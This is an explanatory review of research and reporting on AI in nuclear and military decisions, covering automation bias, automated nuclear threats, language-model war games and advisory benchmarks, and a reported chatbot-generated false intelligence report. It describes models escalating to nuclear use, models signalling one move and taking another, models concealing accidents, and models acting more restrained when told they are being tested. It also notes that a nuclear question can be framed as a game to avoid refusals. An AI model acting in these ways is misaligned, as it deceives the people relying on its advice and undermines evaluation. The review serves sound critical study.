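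Kahn and colleagues describe this as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. Earlier work, such as Paul Lushenko's 2025 experiment in the US military, dealt mainly with trust and attitudes. In their summary, some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views on how the armed forces should use and oversee it. Serving officers could do better than the cadets because they have seen equipment fail, or they could do worse because they have less training in AI and more experience of deferring to official systems. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with mid-career and senior officers and with sergeants. The design also cannot detect errors of omission, which matter a great deal in early warning because the absence of an alert is also information.

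### A simulated nuclear crisis with AI inputs

The workshop that the European Leadership Network reported in February 2026 came closer to the decisions a government would face than aircraft identification, which takes seconds and has a right answer. Its participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers from Europe, North America and Australia. They worked in groups on a fictional nuclear crisis, using a prototype "digital twin", a computer simulation of the setting in which leaders would decide.

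Every group played the same crisis three times. In the first round, participants had diplomatic options and intelligence updates, and could consult each other. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added automated warnings at points where bias might enter the discussion. The warnings did not recommend a decision. During the exercise, participants also saw AI forecasts and threat assessments, often on dashboards with graphs and confidence intervals.

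Participants described trusting the AI selectively. When its output fitted a group's expectations, the group took it as confirmation. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. When it did not fit, groups tended to set it aside without examining it. Few participants recalled asking what the model assumed or how they would detect a mistake in it. Some worried that a leader who saw a low, precise probability of war might take more risks. Others thought the timing of an alert could change what a group talked about, whatever the alert contained. Participants also thought the technology could help by exposing hidden assumptions or suggesting alternatives.

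Selective trust would be a serious problem in a real crisis. If advisers treat forecasts that agree with them as evidence and ignore those that disagree, even poor forecasts can only make them more confident, without making their opinion more accurate. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, people abandon their own opinion and adopt the machine's output.

The workshop was an exploratory exercise, not a controlled trial, and had no comparison group without AI. Its report gives no participant count or numerical results. Everyone played the rounds in the same order, so by the third they already knew the crisis, and any improvement could have come from practice. Much of the evidence is participants' opinions about how leaders would behave, and the organisers had asked them to look for bias. The summary's statement that trust in AI "was shown to be highly selective" is therefore too strong.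 A proper test would give some groups an AI forecast that supports their first view and others one that contradicts it, then measure how much each group changes its view.

### Threats carried out by a machine

Leaders might also reduce human control to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because the other driver knows that he is the only one who can still swerve. An automated launch system could make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way.

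In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people find a nuclear threat more convincing when an AI system would carry it out automatically. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

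The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Compared with those who read that Putin would decide, those who read about the automated system thought nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points more likely if NATO crossed Putin's line. They were also more reluctant to cross it, with 20 per cent strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. A second study of about 1,060 people removed the sentence about a computer having the final say, because it might have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024, a third study showed 117 members of parliament both versions in random order.

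Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence across the three studies "somewhat inconsistent", though each study gave at least some support to the idea that automation makes threats more credible or more effective. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, reports that members of the public thought an automated system more likely to launch by accident, but the MPs did not. Officials who do not expect accidents may be easier to persuade that their country should build such a system.

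Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) warns that this could tempt a government to automate its launch decisions to protect a conquest. The Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, was defensive, and Moscow kept it secret, so it could not have worked as a threat.

The results make the temptation to automate nuclear threats understandable, but they also suggest that doing so would be a mistake. Between 42 and 47 per cent of the people in the first study still supported crossing Putin's line. A leader whose bluff is called can back down and be embarrassed, but an automated system would fire. A false sensor alarm like the one Petrov dismissed in 1983 could also set off the system in the scenario without any NATO attack.

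In the experiment, intelligence agencies also confirmed that the system was switched on, which made the threat more believable than a real one would be. A real opponent might suspect a hidden off switch, since leaders have good reason to want one. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a partly believed claim could add to the pressure, but they did not test this. A leader whose claim was not believed would risk an accident for little or no advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building such systems and urge governments to prepare for opponents who build them.

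### From the public to a president

Experiments on ordinary people predict how leaders will respond to a change in their situation better than they predict what share of leaders will choose war. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Kertzer's analysis of 162 experiments run on both elites and the public, which found that the two groups generally responded to the experimental changes in the same way. But other studies have found large differences between them in overall support for using nuclear weapons, and Pauly found that officials in Cold War games were much more cautious than students. The fact that 56 per cent of participants preferred to bomb Mashhad is therefore poor evidence of how likely a president would be to do so. Participants' weak response to the number of deaths is more likely to hold for leaders too, although the MPs' different view of accidents shows that even such patterns are not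 always shared.

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because junior personnel do it in practice and senior officials do not. Their results probably apply best to staff who classify radar tracks or satellite images and can compare the advice with what they see. A president who hears that an opponent has a 12 per cent chance of responding with nuclear weapons has nothing to compare it with, like the many participants who could not tell the aircraft apart. Presidents may also be closer to the public than to the cadets in their knowledge of AI. Staff who use AI tools can be trained and tested on them, but a busy politician may know AI only moderately well, and in the nine-country study people with a middling background in AI switched most.

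The stakes are harder to reproduce. The cadets earned very little course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Fear of a catastrophe might make officers check more carefully, but the *Vincennes* crew were afraid and rejected the correct answer. No one in the aircraft experiments had to contradict a superior, explain a decision afterwards or keep using the same tool for months, all of which affect how much people rely on a tool at work.

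Shanahan proposes that staffs disclose any use of generative AI in assessments behind nuclear options. The cadets cared little whether their adviser was a person or an algorithm, and much more about how well tested it was. If officers react the same way, an "AI-generated" label may have little effect unless it also states what tests the model has passed. But the adviser described as "extensively tested" in the experiment was wrong as often as the other one, and a model used in a nuclear crisis could honestly be described that way after passing tests only on conventional targeting.

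## Tests of language models on nuclear crises

The advice an AI tool would give matters if officers tend to follow it. Since 2024, researchers have placed language models in fictional crises and recorded their choices. In some tests the model plays a national leader against other models, and in others it advises a government on a single decision. The results range from almost no nuclear use to a launch nearly every time, sometimes for the same model, so a reported rate of nuclear use is hard to interpret without knowing the test's rules.

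### The war games of 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which copies of one model played eight invented nations interacting over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulations started with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times.

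All five models escalated early on, often suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when. Peaceful actions were still more common. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the violent and nuclear actions as rare outliers, though most of the models produced some. The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This suggests that ordinary safety training restrains models somewhat, although the evidence comes from only one model.

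In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. Players had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. AI companies have long since replaced the models in both studies, but later researchers have built on the studies' designs.

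### Three models as nuclear leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models took the roles of the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

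In each turn, the model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own abilities. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls the signal, and separately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's current move, though both could see recent turns. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but did not show the models these values.

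Payne also added accidents. Whenever a side chose an action at the nuclear level, even a threat, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. The program notified only the side whose move it had changed.

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had announced deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of those ended well before the deadline because one side had already won. The models' records against their rivals differed sharply between the two kinds of game.

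| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted accordingly, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it became one of the most aggressive players. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons towards the front) to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning). In one game about mineral deposits, it fired a tactical nuclear weapon on the last turn, after reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover", and won.

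GPT-5.2 lost six games, including all four that had no deadline. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance that its six losses would include all four of those games is about 3 per cent, treating the games as independent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the deadline games also used different scenarios. In one, the opponent plans to overthrow the leader's government. In another, the opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack and, according to the prompt, whoever strikes first "will likely survive and dominate". Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, so the higher stakes may have caused much of the change.

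Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the rules partly explain it. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained ground in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough ground won outright. The prompts also included a warning that a leader who backed down would lose allies or worse. The list of actions had no equivalent of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis, in which both sides removed missiles.

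The rules allowed a side to win by starting an all-out nuclear war. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose that action on the same turn. Otherwise, the attacker could gain enough ground to end the game before the victim could retaliate.

The models' handling of accidents is more worrying. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games, and the prompts invited the side that had suffered it to consider telling its opponent. No side told its opponent that a move had been unintended. Opponents usually read the accidents as deliberate, much as Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack on the U-2. Silence may have helped in this game, because an opponent might back away from a leader who seemed reckless, but threats seldom had that effect. Of 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", 27 per cent led the other side to take a milder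 action on the next turn.

Payne also reads the gaps between signals and actions as deception. Claude did roughly what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Its written reasoning often presented this as strategy. Payne had each model write its reasoning before choosing an action. This makes it less likely that the reasons were invented afterwards, but does not show that they caused the choice.

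### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Press reports said that Payne's models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, while King's College London said that they had threatened or signalled nuclear use. The confusion arises because Payne gives two results that both come to 20 games out of 21, or 95 per cent. The first counts games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and the second counts games in which at least one side took an action with a value of 450 or more, which Payne labels "tactical nuclear use".

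The label is too simple, because the actions above 450 include threats as well as strikes.

| Value | Action | Does a weapon explode? |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | No |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward | No |
| 250 | Demonstrate a weapon by a test or remote explosion | Yes, but not on the opponent |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces | No |
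| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical weapon | Yes |
| 575 | Strike a military base in the opponent's homeland | Yes |
| 725 | Make several tactical strikes and threaten a strategic one | Yes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender | No |
| 950 | Give a final warning before a strategic strike | No |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres | Yes |

A game could therefore count towards the 95 per cent if one side threatened cities without firing anything. It could also count because of an accident, since Payne's totals for each model include what happened in the game, not only what the model chose.

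Payne reports three cases in which a side threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If that count is complete, threats alone can explain at most three of the 20 games, so at least 17 of the 21, or 81 per cent, included a nuclear strike on the opponent. Accidents may have caused some of these strikes. The press reports were closer to what happened than the university's wording, but the article does not support an exact figure of 95 per cent for nuclear use.

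Most of these strikes were limited. Three games reached an all-out attack, but only Gemini launched one deliberately, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached the top of the scale twice, but it had chosen a lower action both times. In one game, it ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and an accident turned them into an attack on cities. Parts of the article still say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

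The rules also rewarded limited nuclear use. A threat against cities gained little ground until a player had fired a tactical weapon, so players had a reason to fire one to make their threats more effective. The only game in which neither player went beyond signalling was between two copies of GPT-5.2, and it lasted all 40 turns. A game between two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh.

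### Models as nuclear advisers

A staff officer is more likely to ask a model for a recommendation than to let it run a country for 40 turns. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, tested models as advisers. They told each model it was advising on nuclear decision-making, described a situation and asked it to recommend one of a fixed set of actions.

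Two specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation, 25 concern arms control, 25 concern whether to build nuclear weapons, and 25 concern how to stop another state from building them. In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear weapons. The researchers inserted the names of real countries and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 different prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times each, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

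For escalation, each model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options together made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Escalation prompts with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
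| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

A model that picked at random would choose a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time, since two of the five options are nuclear. All eight models chose one less often than that, and nearly all their nuclear recommendations were threats. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that recommend nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem normal. The concern is reasonable, but they have no answers from human experts to the same questions for comparison. In some of these situations, such as the loss of half a country's nuclear weapons, many human advisers might also recommend a threat.

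The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five tries on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. But this is a strict measure of consistency. A model that gave one answer 85 per cent of the time would give it all five times on only about 44 per cent of prompts. Some of the differences were also minor, such as between threatening and using conventional force.

More seriously, on 24 per cent of escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent. An officer who asked once and received a nuclear recommendation would not know that asking again might produce a non-nuclear one. Consistency did not guarantee caution, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

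The models' advice varied widely with the country they were advising. Averaged over all eight models, the share of nuclear recommendations was 10 per cent for the United States, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 31 per cent for North Korea. GLM had a wider gap, with 13 per cent for the United States and 55 per cent for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. In a small sample of answers that they read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But a planner who asks a model to play North Korea can probably expect it to turn to nuclear threats more readily than if it played any other country. The country's effect apparently depends on the subject, since an earlier study of general foreign policy by Jensen and other colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter describe,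 found that models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain.

The added sentences had less effect. One version included a warning that the situation threatened the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. It raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear change for the other five models.

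A model's recommendations on escalation were a poor guide to its answers on other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended not escalating more often than any other model, yet it rejected arms control agreements 69 per cent of the time. Every model opposed building new nuclear weapons in almost all of its answers.

### Changing the language, the settings or one sentence

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) compared nine models' advice in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, using a game in which only one of two invented countries has nuclear weapons. The model advises that country on the final round. A launch destroys the opponent, which cannot retaliate, and wins the game. The model is told that the leaders expect to win, and its instructions contain nothing about civilians or ethics.

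In one version the model's side was already winning, so a launch was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended it in 40 per cent of English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, its rate fell from 93 per cent in English to 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side would otherwise lose, the language made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese only when its side was already winning. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language, and four of them almost always did, so asking in Japanese is no safeguard with a model that readily launches in English.

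Touchent then varied the language of the reasoning separately from that of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 37 per cent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and 93 per cent when told to reason in English. The Japanese reasoning used moral terms more often, and Touchent suggests that Japanese vocabulary about survivors of the atomic bomb carries associations that English lacks. This explanation is plausible but speculative, since no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and French also cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero when the model was already winning. Oddly, adding an instruction for Claude to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, a bigger change than switching the original prompt to Japanese.

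Users can also change a model's behaviour on purpose. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word, and lowering it from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Having the model write private notes about de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57 per cent. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

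Results from one small model in one game cannot support Elbaum and Panter's broad conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation notes, but the ten ordinary runs had produced only about six. The score measured only escalation, so nobody knows whether the nations that escalated less defended their interests well or gave in too easily. If about 50 words can reduce a model's escalation this much, different words could presumably increase it. A lower temperature makes answers more predictable but not wiser, so a model whose most likely answer is a nuclear threat would give that answer more often.

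Another difficulty is that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios did not mention nuclear weapons. The average score was 21, but it fell to 7 when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". Scores fell for every model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 27 to almost zero.

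The extra sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of winning had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without it, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was added, mostly because winning and public support mattered less. The sentence may have encouraged the models to be ethical as much as it warned them about a test, and Chupilkin's design cannot separate these effects. Either way, a reassuring score from an obvious safety test may not predict what a model would recommend to a planning staff.

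### Why the same model gets opposite results

Three models appear in both the benchmark and Touchent's game, under nearly the same names and in both cases as advisers.

| Model | Recommended nuclear use in the benchmark's escalation scenarios | Launched in Touchent's game, in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | under 0.01% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.8% | 83–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 53–100% |

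The tests gave the models different incentives, so the hundredfold difference in results does not mean that the models became a hundred times more warlike. In Touchent's game, a launch carries no penalty and guarantees victory, so a model that plays to win will choose it. The benchmark names real countries, some of which could retaliate, and gives the model no instruction to win. Payne's tournament falls in between, because the opponent has nuclear weapons but the rules reward whoever escalates further. In that tournament, GPT-5.2 took an action in the band from 450 upwards on one of the six sides it played in games without a deadline, and on all eight it played in games with one. These tests show how a model responds to particular incentives, not a fixed probability that it would recommend nuclear war.

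Calling a nuclear decision a game may also remove a safeguard. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. An officer who wanted an answer could likewise describe a real crisis as an exercise. But refusals are hard to predict, since the eight models in the benchmark refused only six times in about 380,000 answers, even though it asked about nuclear decisions quite openly.

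Fixed options make answers easy to count but can distort them. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers on escalation, usually proposing a mixture of the listed actions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Some models may therefore have rejected arms control so often partly because the original options did not include conditional cooperation. A real adviser can also ask for more information, suggest a private message or say that the question is badly posed.

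Playing a leader differs from advising one. In Payne's tournament, a model's choice took effect at once, and after a few turns it had a reputation to defend and an opponent that had broken its word. The benchmark's advisers answered a single question with no earlier turns, and a human would still have had to accept their recommendation. But the adviser role does not by itself make a model cautious, since the models in Touchent's game were also advisers. None of these studies put the same model through the same crisis in both roles, which is how the difference could be measured. They also did not test an adviser's less visible work, such as deciding which intelligence to summarise or which options to leave out.

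It is also unclear how the models compare with people. The studies by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players. The officials in Pauly's Cold War records mostly held back from nuclear use, but they were playing different games under different rules. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) made the closest recent comparison in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six models the same briefings and options as American students in four crisis exercises without nuclear choices. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, which only three of the exercises had, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The fall means that a model which matches human judgement at the start of a crisis may not keep doing so. It does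 not prove that the models were getting worse, because another group of students might also have disagreed with the first group.

The six models in that study also agreed with each other slightly more than with the students. This is a slight reason not to rely on two different AI systems to check each other, although the study did not measure whether the models made the same mistakes.

Newer models could behave differently. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025, and Touchent tested a later version, Sonnet 4.6. Chupilkin tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than any model in the three nuclear studies, but asked them only about starting a conventional war. An organisation that used one of these models would also add its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the advice. Jensen and colleagues therefore want each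 finished system tested separately, and they have published their scenarios so that others can put the same questions to new models and to human experts.

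## Reports of AI tools at work in military and intelligence staffs

Jensen and colleagues want researchers to test each finished system, but outsiders would first need to know which systems military staffs use. Governments disclose very little about the systems used in nuclear command. More is known about those used in conventional war, and journalists have described two cases from the American campaign against Iran in detail: a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship and a missile strike on a school.

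### Strategic Command's plans and its tools

American officials have said the most, though they often blur the difference between tools in use and tools they would like to have. In October 2024, months before he told Congress that AI would speed up decisions, General Cotton said it would allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. Closer integration could help commanders coordinate, but it also lets mistakes in conventional intelligence reach nuclear planners more directly.

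Admiral Correll, who succeeded Cotton, has mostly described work in progress. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Nominee Wants More B-21s* quotes him, before he took command, on efforts to build "an automated and AI-ready capability". In 2026 he told an intelligence conference in Florida that AI could flag signs of change long before an analyst would notice them, and could provide decision-support tools and war-gaming systems that quickly model missions. People would still make the key decisions. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* presents these as things AI can do rather than things his command already uses it for. Correll conceded that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that he listed AI among the Pentagon's modernisation efforts at the command's annual Deterrence Symposium, but he again named no tool.

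The automation clearly in service is older technology. Agahi describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and says newer AI might improve them. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers expect AI to play a key role in commanding Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, but the shield's command system is still being developed.

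None of these statements confirms that a language model already advises on nuclear operations. Strategic Command could be keeping such a tool secret, or its staff could be using general-purpose tools that nobody thinks of as nuclear. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has nearly 2 million users, and some of them presumably work for Strategic Command.

Even less is known about the other nuclear-armed states. Gebara (2026), an American Air Force general, told Congress that Russia's new weapons include a nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle. That autonomy concerns how the weapon might travel after launch, not the advice a Russian president would get before ordering one. Companies in France and China market AI decision-support tools to commanders of conventional forces. Israel has used AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, where, according to the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, soldiers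 often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. No reliable public account describes a modern AI tool at work in the nuclear command of Russia, France, China, Israel, Britain, India, Pakistan or North Korea.

### The Chinese ship

The publicly known AI error that came closest to a confrontation between nuclear powers happened outside nuclear command. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command used intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest to ask a chatbot about the ship, which was in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the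 cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

CNN's sources are all anonymous, and they do not all support the same claims. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage in which CNN describes which sources made which claims.

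| Detail | Basis in CNN's report |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four people |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military planes were in the air | One of those two and another person |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One person |
| What the ship was carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government one | Unclear |
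| How officials recognised the mistake | Not explained |

Many outlets repeated the story within a day, but they relied on CNN, so their reports do not confirm it. Some also changed details. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the boarding party and the planes to all four sources. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas in CNN's text the analyst wrote it and other officials found the problem. Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the underlying intelligence, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*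 (2026).

If the account is right, the analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. This is plausible, because research from the Wharton business school, which Defense One summarised in March 2026, found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. But Keating points out that CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst used AI. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear link, or it may have misread an ambiguous item that a person could also have misread. The analyst may even have checked the answer and still believed it.

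The mistake was harder to notice because the finding was in the standard format and looked like any other intelligence report. Someone who received a chatbot's raw answer would probably have asked where it came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, who was an Air Force intelligence officer before she ran war games, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from and how uncertain it was. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the sources. The case also fits Shanahan's warning that leaders may not know a model shaped what they are reading, since officials apparently learned of the AI only when they investigated.

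The final check worked, but only after planes had taken off. Officials had time for it because a cargo ship is slow and aircraft can turn back. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had only minutes, but some could compare the processed warning with direct sensor data. The people who received the ship report apparently had nothing similar at hand, so somebody had to decide to look for the evidence.

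The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. Boarding the ship could have led to shooting if its crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby, but China might also have only protested. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none, and China protested furiously, but there was no fighting. The *Yinhe* case also shows that analysts can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. AI may have made the 2026 mistake quicker to make and easier to believe, but nobody has shown that it made such mistakes more common.

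### The Pentagon's strategy and the missing standard

The analyst worked for a military that was trying to spread AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, promising to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes the strategy's aim as an "AI-first" force. The strategy covers decision support from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it, and includes a project to turn intelligence into military capability faster. According to a memo announcing the strategy, three million civilian and military personnel would get leading AI models "at all classification levels".

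Officials defend this speed by saying the United States might have to fight China or another opponent that uses AI to stay ahead. Wide access also has a practical advantage, because the people who do a job often know best where a tool would help.

The Pentagon still has principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable and personnel to use appropriate judgement. But CNN reported that organisations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The requirement for "appropriate judgement" leaves unclear whether an analyst should read the original manifest or ask a colleague to check the answer.

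Some variety in the rules for checking is reasonable, since checking an estimate of fuel needs is different from checking a claim about nuclear components. It becomes a problem when a document leaves the office that wrote it, because a commander elsewhere sees the standard format but cannot tell whether the office followed strict rules or none. A common standard would therefore help most with reports that circulate widely. Even without one, analysts could apply existing rules to a chatbot's answer. American intelligence agencies have long required them to describe their uncertainty and the quality of their sources.

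The tools also change quickly. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) recounts media reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in operations against the leaders of Venezuela and Iran. After Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon cancelled the company's contract and turned to OpenAI. Anything staffs had learned about when to distrust Claude may not have applied to its replacement.

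### The strike on the school in Minab

In late February 2026, on the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American investigators concluded that US forces were probably responsible. The strike was conventional, but it shows how a staff working fast can miss an error despite several rounds of human review.

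Many people first blamed AI for the strike on the school. The military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that pulls together intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven used Claude to scan and summarise documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that the school was one of 1,000 targets the military struck that day. Neither figure shows that the software selected the school, or that anyone would have left it off the list without AI.

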